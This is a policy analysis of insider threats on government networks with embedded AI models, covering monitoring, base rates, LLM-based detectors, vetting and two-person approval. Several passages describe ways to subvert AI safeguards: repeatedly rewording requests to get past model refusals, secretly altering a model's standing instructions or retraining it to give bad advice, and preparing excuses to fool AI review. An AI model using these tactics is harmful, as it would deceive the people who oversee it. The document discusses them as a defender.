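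A case at the Food and Drug Administration shows how monitoring can expose whistleblowers. In 2010 the agency put monitoring software on the computers of scientists who had complained about the way it approved medical devices. The software captured keystrokes and screen images, two of the capabilities now required on classified networks. According to a 2012 *New York Times* investigation, it collected messages to members of Congress, lawyers and journalists. The agency said it was looking for leaks of companies' confidential information. In 2014 an inspector general accepted that concern as reasonable but found that the agency had not properly considered beforehand whether such intrusive monitoring was appropriate.

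Several laws protect people who report wrongdoing through approved channels:

- The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most civilian federal employees but excludes the intelligence agencies.
- The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gave intelligence staff a route to Congress through an inspector general, but no protection against retaliation.
- Presidential Policy Directive 19, which President Obama signed in October 2012, forbade retaliation against intelligence employees. It also forbade agencies across the government to retaliate by taking away someone's clearance.
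- Congress put the directive's main protections into law in 2014 and extended them to intelligence contractors in 2018.

Under the directive, an employee who has exhausted the agency's own review can ask for a second review by a panel of three inspectors general. The panel can recommend a remedy but cannot order one.

These rules deal mainly with retaliation after a disclosure. A private question to a chatbot may not count as a disclosure, since the employee has not yet reported anything to anyone. The 2011 order bans using insider threat programmes to detect lawful disclosures, but the ban is little help because the order, by its own terms, creates no right enforceable in court. The employee's best legal protection may therefore begin only after a reviewer has read the questions.

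### Political loyalty

Flagging users for political hostility would mostly produce a list of the government's critics. Political disaffection can be a warning sign, since it was part of Nathan Laatsch's motive. But if a third of the Defense Department's three million staff disliked the sitting president, that would be a million people, almost none of them spies.

The technology to build such a list already exists. INSA's *Recommendations When Using AI in Insider Risk Management*, a paper from an intelligence industry group, describes companies using AI to detect "emotional disengagement" in employees' messages. Such software could probably also detect disapproval of a president.

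Officials have also recently used security tools or workplace records in politically charged ways. In February 2025, a conservative magazine published messages from a chat service that the NSA runs for intelligence staff, including discussions of gender transition and sex. The Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, then said that more than 100 people would lose their jobs and clearances. The agencies had some grounds for discipline, since the service was for official work. But the magazine published the messages as part of a campaign against diversity programmes, which shows that private chat records can be used for political ends once they leave the security office.

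The *New York Times* reported in July 2025 that the FBI had used polygraph tests to ask senior staff whether they had criticised its director, Kash Patel. Reuters reported in April 2025, citing unnamed sources, that managers at the Environmental Protection Agency had heard that Elon Musk's government efficiency team was using AI to search staff communications for hostility to Musk or President Trump. The agency said it was not using AI in the personnel decisions it made with the team. The Reuters report is weaker evidence than the other two cases, though the search it describes would now be technically easy.

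### Limits on reading the logs

An agency could log every prompt but restrict when the log may be read. Before opening a person's prompts, an analyst might need a written reason based on some other record, such as an unexplained bulk download. This would protect most users from casual scrutiny and keep the evidence available for a real inquiry. It would miss an insider whose only warning sign was a question, but that loss is smaller than it seems because most questions are ambiguous.

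Hiding users' names would help during the first review. DTEX already replaces usernames and email addresses with codes in its monitoring data. The text of a prompt may still identify the user, for example if it mentions a unit, a supervisor and an illness together.

Agencies could also ban triggers based on political opinions or on questions about how to report wrongdoing. The task force's guide notes that many programmes already tell staff not to use their powers for political purposes or against whistleblowers, but it presents this as good practice, which is weaker than a binding rule. Monitoring plans are often classified, so employees could not check whether an agency obeyed the ban. Somebody with a clearance and no stake in the programme would have to inspect the triggers and a record of every search.

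Inspectors general are the obvious people to review the search records, but they are not independent enough. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the one at the Defense Department. If the congressional intelligence and armed services committees also received the records, no single official could end the oversight by firing someone.

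## Finding a few harmful insiders among millions of users

Analysts cannot read everything an agency records, so software has to flag the people whose activity deserves a closer look. Harmful insiders are so rare that even very accurate software will be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. Embedded models make this harder by changing what normal activity looks like, although AI could also make flags easier to check.

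### Scoring departures from normal

A fixed trigger, such as an alert for any print job over 500 pages, treats everyone alike. Behaviour analytics instead learns what is normal for each person and looks for departures from it. It works in three steps:

1. The software uses weeks or months of logs to build a baseline for each person, covering things like logon times, files opened and emails sent outside the organisation.
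2. It compares each new day with the baseline and gives the day a score.
3. It sends the days with the highest scores to an analyst.

For a single kind of activity, a simple score is:

**score = (today's count − usual count) ÷ usual variation**

Suppose a supply clerk usually opens 40 files a day, give or take about 10. If the clerk opens 90 files on Thursday, the score is (90 − 40) ÷ 10 = 5, which is very unusual. The software may also compare the clerk with a peer group, such as the other supply clerks. If they all opened about 90 files that day because of a stocktake, the analyst can ignore the alarm.

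Modern detectors combine many measures, often in a neural network, so their scores are harder to interpret. Angdembay (2026) points out in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* that a high score may mean that the day was unusual for that worker, that the worker differs from the people the detector learned from, or that the record contains details that are hard to predict.

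Baselines work badly for new employees and for long-serving spies. A new employee doesn't have one yet, and Jareh Dalke tried to pass secrets to Russia after less than four weeks at the NSA. A long-serving spy's baseline includes the spying, and Hanssen searched the FBI's case system for his own name so often that software comparing him only with his own past might have treated the searches as normal. Honest people also change projects and habits, so analysts have to keep adjusting the software. According to *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI agents in cybersecurity, detectors still produce far more false positives than analysts can review.

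### Forty insiders among four million

How many alarms are false depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of a population that has the property being tested for. Take a workforce of 4,000,000, about the number of clearance holders under continuous vetting, and assume that 40 of them are harmful insiders. The base rate is then 1 in 100,000. Assume also that a behaviour test catches 90% of harmful insiders and wrongly flags 1% of loyal staff. (All these figures are invented, and nobody knows the real number of harmful insiders.)

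The test catches 36 of the 40, but it also flags about 40,000 loyal people. A flagged person has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, even though the test classifies 99% of the workforce correctly. For half of the people it flags to be harmful, the test could wrongly flag only about one loyal person in 111,000.

The agency could run a follow-up test on everyone flagged. If that test catches 80% of harmful insiders and wrongly flags 1% of loyal people, about 29 harmful insiders and 400 loyal people remain flagged.

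| Group | Harmful | Loyal | Share who are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole workforce | 40 | 3,999,960 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the behaviour test | 36 | 40,000 | 0.09% |
| Also flagged by an independent follow-up | 29 | 400 | 6.7% |
| Also flagged by a follow-up that repeats many of the same mistakes | 29 | 12,000 | 0.24% |

The third row assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report on using lie detectors to screen staff for security risks, explains that the error rates of successive tests multiply only if the tests are independent. Two analyses of the same computer logs probably aren't, because an administrator who works nights and copies large files could set off both for the same innocent reason. In the last row, the follow-up wrongly flags 30% of the loyal people whom the behaviour test had already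 flagged, and most of the benefit disappears.

Records of a different kind, such as debts or foreign travel, are more likely to provide independent evidence. They can still be correlated with the behaviour test, since someone posted abroad may both travel a lot and log on at odd hours. However independent the follow-up is, it wrongly clears seven of the 36 harmful insiders whom the behaviour test had caught.

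Checking 40,000 people once, at an hour each, would take 20 analysts about a year. That would be worthwhile to find 36 harmful insiders, if an hour were enough to recognise them. But behaviour analytics usually scores each person's activity daily, and a 1% false alarm rate per day would produce 40,000 false alarms every working day, enough to occupy 5,000 analysts. If those alarms fell at random, about 92% of loyal staff would get at least one in a year of 250 working days. In practice, they would probably fall repeatedly on people with unusual jobs.

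### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

The polygraph report contains a well-known version of this calculation. It imagines 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, which is a base rate a hundred times higher than in the example above. It also assumes that the polygraph scores 0.90 on an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The examiners can set the test to be sensitive or lenient:

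| Setting | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal staff who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 | 4.9% |

The National Research Council thought even this was too optimistic. All 57 studies it used to measure accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, so the examiner could ask about a particular act. Screening questions are vaguer, and a trained spy may know how to manipulate the readings. The council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening employees, though the tests might still deter some people or prompt admissions from those who believed they worked.

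The National Research Council found that the base rate affects the ratio of false to true alarms much more than a polygraph's accuracy or threshold does, and its reasoning applies to any test of similar accuracy. One of its examples is a polygraph with an accuracy of 0.80, set to catch half of those who lie. Someone who fails that test has an 81% chance of lying if half of the people tested are lying, but only a 0.4% chance if one in 1,000 is.

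Behaviour analytics should therefore work much better after a leak than in routine screening. If 200 people had opened a leaked file and one of them had leaked it, the invented behaviour test would produce on average 0.9 true alarms and 2 false ones, so about 31% of its alarms would be right. Behaviour analytics should also be better at finding careless people than spies. If 1% of the workforce mishandled data, the same test would flag about 36,000 of them, along with 39,600 people who had done nothing wrong.

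Doctors can often follow a weak screening test with a more accurate one. The council found no such test to follow the polygraph, so it advised agencies to treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate. Directive 4 now takes much the same approach.

Insider threat programmes seem to have accepted part of this argument. In *Managing Insider Risk and Organizational Resilience* (West Point Press, 2024), Stephanie Jaros and Jonathan Roginski write that the rarity of serious incidents led programmes to move from predicting threats to managing risk. They want to go further and call the work "workforce protection", because a bad workplace can keep causing problems after a troublesome employee has left.

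### Detectors tested on made-up data

Published research cannot yet replace the invented 90% and 1% with real figures, because organisations rarely release logs of what their employees do. Many researchers instead use the CERT dataset, a series of simulated workplace logs. In *Bridging the Gap*, Glasser and Lindauer (2013) describe how they built it for a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The simulated employees have friends, interests, personalities and varying job satisfaction, and a few act out threats devised with help from counterintelligence experts. In one scenario, an employee whose colleagues have lost their jobs becomes less punctual and uploads company documents to Dropbox.

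Glasser and Lindauer had no comparable real data, so they chose most of the settings by judgement. Their logs were much cleaner than the real ones that the DARPA researchers later worked with. They argued that researchers can use such data to test whether software finds the heaviest users of USB drives, but not whether those people are more likely to be malicious.

Harmful insiders are also far too common in it. In one version, 99 of the 2,000 employees are malicious. That is about 5%, nearly 5,000 times the base rate in the example of four million.

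Tests on samples with an even higher share of malicious activity can make a detector look better than it is. In *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026) had one language model rate groups of ten log entries on 17 kinds of risk, then had another use the ratings to decide whether the activity was malicious. Their best version caught 94.5% of the malicious groups, and 48.6% of its alarms were right.

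But 46% of the sample was malicious, so a program that flagged everything would have done almost as well on the second measure. The results imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 86% of the harmless groups. The test was hard because the harmless entries came from the insiders' own logs around the time of their thefts. It therefore included none of the 1,901 loyal employees, so it doesn't show how often the detector would wrongly flag them. Alghamdi and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller share of alarms would be right if most activity were harmless.

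Other tests were more realistic because most of the activity in them was harmless. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025) gave two language models 385 made-up log messages, four of which showed a threat. Both models found all four in every run, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 also raised 35 to 42 false alarms per run, and OpenAI's GPT-4o raised 165 to 174. Sonnet classified about 90% of the messages correctly, while a program that never raised an alarm would have classified 99% correctly.

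Finding four threats out of four is weak evidence of a high catch rate, since a detector that found only half of all threats would catch all four one time in 16. Sonnet may also have had an advantage, because Gelman and colleagues used it to create the messages. Both models are now well out of date.

Newer models did better in *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026), which tested ten of them in a simulated company. The company had three problem employees: one careless, one disgruntled and one malicious. The main results cover the last two, and every model caught both. During a period with no wrongdoing, most of the models flagged only one of 48 innocent employees, or 2.1%, but Meta's Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39, or 81%. Among four million people, even the 2.1% rate would produce more than 80,000 false alarms. With only 48 employees in the test, the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

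The simulation also gave the models hints that a real network would probably lack. When the malicious employee moved stolen files out after collecting them over several days, the log entry included the day the collecting had started. Linking such events across days is one of the hardest parts of the job.

Angdembay found a different problem. A detector trained on the ordinary days of simulated CERT workers gave scores that partly reflected who a person was, as well as what they did. It scored a person's day of misuse above one of their own normal days 68% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. This rose to 85% when the score counted only what people did and left out how well the detector had predicted details such as their place in the organisation and their personality. An analyst could not easily discover this from an automated explanation of the alarm, because the internal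 patterns that supposedly explained the alarms mattered no more to the detector on days of misuse than on normal days.

Detectors also do worse when simulated behaviour is more varied. In ChimeraLog, a newer dataset, AI agents play the employees. Its creators' page, *Dataset and Source Code*, reports that existing detectors averaged 0.83 on ChimeraLog and 0.99 on CERT, on a score that combines the share of threats caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Help Net Security's *Why a new AI tool could change how we test insider threat* (2025) reports that detectors trained on datasets like CERT often fail on live networks.

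Made-up data is good enough to find bugs and to show that one detector is clearly worse than another on the same task. Catch rates measured on it apply only to insiders who behave as the designers imagined. It is a particularly poor guide to false alarms, which come from odd but innocent behavior that the designers did not think of.

Agencies could measure false alarms by running a detector on their own networks for a few months without acting on the results. Nearly everyone flagged would be loyal, so they could estimate the false alarm rate without knowing who the spies were. To estimate the catch rate, they could ask volunteers to act out thefts without warning the analysts. The volunteers would not behave exactly like spies, but they would be working among real colleagues on a real network.

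### When everyone's assistant reads hundreds of files

An embedded model can make the number of files someone reads almost useless as a warning sign. Suppose the supply clerk and everyone else in the office now use one as an assistant. The clerk's daily total rises from 40 files to 400, and its typical variation rises from 10 files to 150. Reading 50 extra files used to raise the score by 5 points but now raises it by only a third of a point.

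The change would be most disruptive when the assistant first arrived, because everyone's activity would look unusual compared with their own past and the agency would have to build new baselines. If someone was stealing files during that period, their new baseline would include the theft.

Extending the earlier example shows how much this could matter. The extended example assumes that scores follow bell curves, as the polygraph report did for simplicity, and that AI use doubles the normal variation in everyone's scores without widening the average gap between harmful insiders and loyal staff. If the agency kept the false alarm rate at 1%, the catch rate would fall from 90% to about 30%, or from 36 insiders to 12. To keep catching 36, it would have to flag about 30% of loyal staff, or 1.2 million people. The doubling is invented, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of how AI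 assistants affect insider threat detection on a real network.

Other signals would weaken too. Logging on at three in the morning means less if agents routinely work overnight. A clerk who ran a script used to stand out, but now any clerk's AI assistant might write one. Unskilled insiders also made mistakes, such as trying commands that failed or opening dozens of irrelevant folders, and a model can help them avoid many of these. An agent may also run commands that fail, but honest colleagues' agents will do the same, so these failures would be less suspicious.

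*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of unapproved AI agents, suggests that behaviour alone may not even reveal whether a person or an agent is at work. The study tested detection methods on a Windows computer using 12 artificial agents and various ordinary programs. Some of the programs behaved exactly like an agent but connected to a service unrelated to AI. Two behaviour-based rules wrongly flagged all of these programs. A detector that also identified the remote service flagged none of them and found every agent in most of its runs, though it often missed an agent that connected only occasionally.

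This was a small test on one machine and did not involve insiders, but it supports a practical remedy for approved models. Their logs should already tie each action to a user, and could also record whether the user or the software performed it. Detectors could then keep separate baselines for the two and compare the files an agent reads with the task it was given. This would restore some of the lost information, although a thief could still hide among colleagues whose assistants also read hundreds of files.

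Signs that material is leaving the network should remain more reliable. An assistant gives a clerk no new reason to copy files to a removable drive or send them to a private email address. Printing is also still fairly informative, as long as people don't start printing everything their assistants write. A person who memorizes a short summary will avoid all of these checks, as Montes did by carrying information out in memory.

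### Using models to check the alarms

The best argument for AI in detection is that it could review the alarms. An analyst with a few minutes per case cannot read someone's work orders, travel records and calendar, but a model can. *Rising From the Ashes* predicts that AI agents will learn what behaviour is normal for each person and role and explain why an event looks suspicious.

Flynt's simulation offers some early evidence. Llama 3.3 70B first flagged 41 people, then studied each person's full record. The second stage cleared 38 of the 39 innocent people and kept both guilty employees on the list. The remaining innocent person was the victim of a colleague who had tricked his way into that person's account. Seven other models also failed to clear the victim. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral's Devstral 2 cleared the victim, whose normal work had continued on the usual devices during the intruder's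 session.

If a reviewing model did as well on a real network, it would reduce 40,000 false alarms to about 1,000. An agency could also flag more people for the model to review. In the bell-curve example, AI use had cut the number of insiders caught to 12. Raising the false alarm rate from 1% to 10% would bring that number back up to 28 but produce 400,000 false alarms. The model would leave about 10,000 of those for people to investigate. At an hour each, five analysts could investigate them in a year, provided the software scored each person once a year and not every day.

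That calculation relies on one result from a simulation with two guilty employees, so it cannot show how often the model would clear a real spy. The review also requires a machine to read the records of 400,000 loyal people to find 28 harmful ones. An insider who knows how the review works could prepare excuses, such as a calendar entry about an archive move on the day of a large download. The model should therefore check explanations against records that the person cannot edit.

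Even good review cannot catch an insider whom the detector never flags, and such misses are the main danger when everyone's behaviour becomes noisier. AI-assisted review probably still makes up for much of the lost detection of slow thefts, which give an agency weeks to investigate an alarm.

Sabotage leaves much less time to respond, and a model can review an alarm in seconds, so an agency might want to let it lock accounts without waiting for a person. Locking every account that the behaviour test flagged would shut out 40,000 loyal people each day at a 1% daily false alarm rate. If the model reviewed those alarms first and cleared 38 of every 39, it would still lock out about 1,000 loyal people each day.

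## Extra approval and closer vetting for the most dangerous functions

An agency could add protections to the few functions that could do the most damage, whoever is using them, instead of locking accounts whenever software raises an alarm. Nuclear weapons units and some biology laboratories already vet certain staff more closely than a clearance requires, and nuclear units also make people work in pairs. Working in pairs is the better practice to copy for AI models, because closer vetting is expensive and there is little evidence that it identifies harmful insiders.

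### Reliability checks for nuclear work

Clearance decisions mostly concern whether a person will keep secrets and follow rules. Someone who handles a nuclear bomb must also be sober, healthy and competent on the day. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual last updated in 2022, adds these steps to a clearance:

1. The certifying official, usually the unit's commander, confirms that the person's clearance rests on a recent investigation, normally one completed within five years.
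2. Medical staff check the person's health records for anything that could affect reliability.
3. The commander reads the personnel file and interviews the person.
4. The person takes a drug test and shows the potential to do the job competently.
5. After certification, the commander and colleagues keep watching for problems, and everyone in the programme must report their own problems as well as other people's.

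A commander who has doubts about someone can suspend them for three months at a time, up to a year, or start the process of permanently removing their certification. Permanent removal requires written reasons and a review by another official.

This programme takes skill into account, which is unusual for a security programme. Missile crews and technicians who modify weapons have both access and technical knowledge, so they hold "critical" posts, which require eligibility for Top Secret. Drivers and crane operators can get close to a weapon but lack technical knowledge, so they hold "controlled" posts, which require only Secret. Clerks and cooks without access need no certification.

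That distinction would not work well on a computer network with a capable model, because the model can give a clerk much of a technician's knowledge. It should work better around actual weapons, where knowledge is less useful without practice. An agency that copied the scheme for AI would do better to sort people by what they can make the system do.

The Energy Department, which builds and maintains the weapons, has stricter rules. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* (2004) covers posts with access to nuclear explosives, to the most sensitive nuclear material, or to information about weaknesses in how the department protects them in transit. People in these posts need a Q clearance, the department's rough equivalent of Top Secret. Each year they undergo a supervisor's review, a medical and psychological assessment, a management evaluation and a security review. They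 also take at least one random drug test and one random alcohol test a year, with at most two hours' notice. Anyone who takes five days of sick leave in a row must see the programme's medical staff before returning to normal duties.

Supervisors must look out for hostility towards colleagues and signs of unusual stress, because automated record checks miss these recent grievances and troubles. A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must remove them from sensitive duties immediately. This is a precaution and not in itself a reason to cut the person's pay, which should make supervisors less reluctant to act. A favourable clearance decision does not guarantee certification, so the department can take someone off nuclear duties without having to show that they should lose their clearance.

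Before managers nominate a new kind of post for the programme, they must ask whether tighter controls would remove the danger and, if so, adopt them where practicable. The same rule would suit AI models. If an office manager's agent does not need to delete records, the agency should remove that permission, which is cheaper and more reliable than assessing the manager's mental health every year.

### Checks on people who work with dangerous pathogens

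Most research on dangerous pathogens is unclassified, so many of the scientists have no clearance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, nobody may work with a listed pathogen or toxin until the Attorney General has assessed the person and health or agriculture officials have approved their access. The Attorney General mainly checks for legal disqualifications, such as a serious conviction or links to a terrorist organisation.

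For Tier 1, the most dangerous group on the list, each laboratory must add its own suitability checks. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* suggests reviewing a person's work history, qualifications, criminal record and references, and interviewing them. Laboratories must then keep monitoring the person and give staff a way to report worrying behaviour, including their own.

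The government tightened its rules on pathogens after someone mailed anthrax spores in 2001, killing five people and sickening 17. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army biodefence scientist, who died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A panel of experts later reviewed his medical records and, according to CBS News' *Panel*, found that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from access to anthrax. Checks existed, but people did not carry them out. Ivins left that history off his annual medical forms, and investigators never interviewed a psychiatrist he had named to them. In his last months at the laboratory, many colleagues saw his condition getting worse and did not report it, much as members of Teixeira's unit failed to report him fully.

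### What closer vetting costs

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Personnel Reliability Program Reworked* reports that the nuclear programme covered 12,000 airmen in 2012 and took nearly 38,000 hours of administrative work on bases. That is only about three hours per person, not counting the time when qualified people were barred from working. Bases suspended staff for routine dental appointments and sprained ankles, and some conscientious people put off medical care to avoid letting down their teams.

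The Defense Department simplified the programme after reviews in 2014. Two years later, the Air Force reassessed 3,167 security staff whom the programme had excluded and found that 2,628 of them (83%) could now qualify, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise*. Not all of these exclusions had been mistakes, because some people had since recovered from an injury or illness. Others benefited from rule changes. The old rules had treated poor job performance after hypnosis as a possible reason for exclusion.

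After the Ivins case, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, considered a similar national programme for pathogen research. Its *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) found very little evidence that the additional assessments could detect people who posed an insider threat. The board advised against a national programme, partly because the burden might drive good scientists into other fields or countries. The National Academies were also concerned that intrusive or unfair screening might make people disgruntled, though they found no clear evidence that it did.

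AI would make the cost problem much worse if agencies defined the dangerous group too broadly. A programme for 12,000 people is manageable, but GenAI.mil has had more than two million users in a week, and yearly psychological assessments for all of them would be impractical.

### The two-person rule

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to approve or perform an action together, so it does not depend on anyone spotting the disloyal person in advance. In nuclear work, both people must be present, and each must know enough about the task to recognise when the other does something wrong. The Defense Department's manual also forbids pairing two people who are only provisionally certified.

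After Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency would introduce a two-person rule for system administrators. In August he said the agency planned to cut about 90% of its roughly 1,000 administrator posts by automating the work.

The NSA carried out only part of its plans. In August 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that the agency had introduced two-person access controls for its data centres and machine rooms but did not consistently lock the server racks inside. The report also found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access or fully installed the software meant to monitor them. That month, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had been taking classified material home for about two decades.

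Requiring a second person at the door of a machine room can stop someone from reaching a server alone, but administrators do most of their work from a desk. For AI models, requiring a second person to approve particular commands is more relevant. The public record does not seem to show whether the NSA ever required such approval across its networks.

### Three tiers of model functions

Agencies could divide what a model does into three tiers and ask for more protection in each:

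| Tier | Examples | Who may use it | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Asking questions, drafting, summarising files the user may read | Everyone with an account | Normal permissions and logs |
| Restricted | Searching several offices' files, changing records in a shared system | People whose role and current task require it | Limits on volume |
| Two-person | Deleting or exporting records in bulk, changing permissions, turning off logs, retraining the model | A small trained group | A second person's approval each time |

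Suppose a records manager at an air base wants to clear out duplicate personnel files. The manager first asks how long bases must keep such files, a question anyone could ask. The manager then tells an agent to look for duplicates at three bases. The system confirms that the manager's role and task allow this search, and the agent finds 4,200 duplicates.

When the manager asks the agent to delete the 4,200 supposed duplicates, the system stops the agent. It saves the exact command and list of files, then sends both to a randomly chosen records manager at a different base. That reviewer compares 30 of the files with their originals and finds that in two cases the file and the original belong to a father and son with the same name. If the sample is typical, about 280 of the 4,200 files are not duplicates, so the reviewer sends the request back.

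After the manager corrects the list, the approver checks a new sample and approves the deletion. A separate program, which the model cannot control, then runs the saved command once and keeps the deleted files recoverable for 30 days. If the manager adds a file after approval, the list no longer matches the saved one and the program does not run. The system also counts each person's deletions over a week. Otherwise, a saboteur could split one large request into 420 requests for ten files each and never reach the top tier.

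A rule like this might have stopped the Akhter brothers, who could delete databases without anyone else's approval. But they both worked for the same company, so under a badly designed rule they could have approved each other's requests.

Collusion of that kind is common enough to plan for, as Parker's cases of computer abuse showed. Choosing the approver at random helps, because a saboteur with one accomplice among 40 approvers has only a 1 in 40 chance of getting that person. But being able to cancel and resubmit the request 20 times would raise the chance to about 40%, so a resubmitted request should go back to the original approver. Approvers also need to prove who they are with something harder to share than a password. Schulte's colleagues shared administrator passwords, and in an office like that one person could both make a request and approve it.

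Approval out of habit is probably a bigger weakness. If a proper check takes ten minutes and an approver receives 60 requests a day, the checks would take ten hours, so the approver will start approving requests without reading them. The agency can keep the top tier small and occasionally send approvers a request with a deliberate error to see whether they notice. A model could help by explaining an unfamiliar script, but the person making the request must not be able to influence the explanation. The approver should also understand enough to question it, because two people who both trust the same model's summary provide little more protection than one.

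Delay matters most in an emergency. An administrator who discovers an attack at three in the morning shouldn't have to wait for a colleague to wake up and approve disconnecting a computer. Disconnecting it is easy to reverse, so the system could allow it immediately, alert several people and require a review the next day. Deleting the computer's logs is hard to reverse and can wait until morning. Laboratories have also resisted the rule. NSABB's *Public Consultation on Personnel Reliability* recorded a general lack of support for applying it to pathogen research.

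### Privileged users of a model

Security rules have traditionally used "privileged user" to mean system administrators, who can create accounts, change permissions and read other people's files. Some people without any of those powers can now affect a whole organisation's work through a model.

An embedded model usually receives standing instructions on how to behave before each conversation. Someone who can edit these instructions could tell the model to leave out reports that mention a particular company. Thousands of analysts would then get incomplete answers, even though nobody had altered a file or a permission. Few would notice, because each answer would still look reasonable.

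It would be impractical to treat everyone who builds an agent as a privileged user, since the War Department has counted hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil. A better test is how many other people a change affects and how easily they could detect it:

| What the person does | People affected | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|
| Builds an agent for personal use | Mainly the builder | The agent gets no rights that the builder lacks |
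| Publishes an agent for colleagues | Everyone who uses it | Someone else reviews it first |
| Writes the model's standing instructions | Every user | A second person approves each change, and the system keeps old versions |
| Retrains the model | Every user, in ways that are hard to detect | Two-person approval and closer vetting |
| Manages the prompt logs | Anyone under investigation, and the investigators | The person has none of the other powers |

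Retraining deserves the strictest treatment because its effects are the hardest to inspect. A reviewer can read a page of standing instructions in a few minutes, but nobody can tell from a model's billions of internal numbers that someone has taught it to give bad advice on one subject. The two people therefore need to check the training data and the training program before the work starts, and test the model afterwards. This group should be small, and yearly reviews like the Energy Department's might be worthwhile for it. The evidence for such programmes is weak, though, so they should not be the only safeguard.

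### Staff at AI companies

Many of the people who train the models on government networks work for private companies, which face an insider threat of their own. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly putting a recording device in a conference room. Officials believe the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the device in San Francisco on or around 30 September. The engineer had joined the company only in 2025, according to Forlini's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (2026).

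Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* (2026) adds that the engineer lost the job and is accused of using AI chatbots to help plan the recording. No court has ruled on these allegations. Tiered access to a model would not have prevented such a recording, because a microphone picks up whatever people say in the room.

Researchers interviewed for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. RAND had already set out what such controls might involve in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to protect the techniques that make AI models better. These techniques are harder to protect than a trained model, which a company can keep on a few secure servers.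 A valuable technique may be short enough to explain in one conversation, and may exist in code, documents and many people's heads.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways in which such techniques could leak and described five levels of security. They mainly recommend dividing knowledge so that fewer people know the whole of any secret. Formal insider threat programmes first appear at the third level, which the team thinks companies can probably achieve now. The top two levels add measures such as government-standard vetting, isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel, and companies might need the government's help with some of these.

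Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues that staff who work on the riskiest models should have federal vetting and clearances. The case is strongest for people who can change a model the military relies on. It is weaker for a company's whole research staff, because AI researchers exchange ideas constantly, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect strict secrecy to make them less productive. Clearances also leave a good deal of risk, since Hanssen, Montes and Laatsch all had them. RAND's security levels are mainly meant to stop theft, so a company worried about an employee tampering with a model would also need a two-person rule for training.

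### When the model refuses

AI companies train their models to refuse some harmful requests, and a refusal works a little like a second person withholding approval. It takes no time, and nobody can bribe or threaten the model. But the model rarely has information about the user's job, and the user can keep rewording the request, as some participants in RAND's hacking trial did.

Refusals also hinder government work, because an intelligence analyst may have a good reason to ask for a summary of a bomb-making manual or an explanation of a computer virus. Anthropic said in June 2025 that its Claude Gov models, made for national security agencies, refuse less often when they work with classified material. This helps disloyal analysts as well as honest ones. Refusals are therefore a weaker safeguard on the networks with the most valuable secrets, and agencies there have to rely more on their own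 controls.

Companies have dealt with a similar problem in cybersecurity by limiting who can use their strongest models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, including large technology companies, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. The same month, OpenAI offered a version of GPT-5.4 that was more willing to help with security work, but only to people and teams it had verified. Under this kind of tiered access, the developer can check that a customer is a bank but is unlikely to know which of the bank's employees has a grudge.

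A government agency knows much more about its own staff, so it can better set limits by role. Refusals are most useful for the few things no user should ever do with a model, such as telling it to hide its actions from the log.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over whether a supplier should also set limits on the government as a whole. The department wanted to use the company's AI for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The company has since challenged in court its designation as a supply-chain risk.

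The department said that it had no interest in mass surveillance, which it called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. It objected to a private company deciding what the military could do. On this view, elected leaders, the courts and the chain of command already set the limits, and commanders cannot plan operations around software whose supplier might object partway through. There is also a security argument for this position, because if a company can restrict a model after delivery, the department has to trust employees of that company who have a great deal of power over a military system.

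Anthropic replied that AI models were not yet reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons. It also argued that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. Agencies can buy scattered records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a model can combine them into a detailed account of someone's life. The aggregation problem therefore affects citizens' privacy as well as the government's secrets. Anthropic added that its two exceptions had not affected any government mission.

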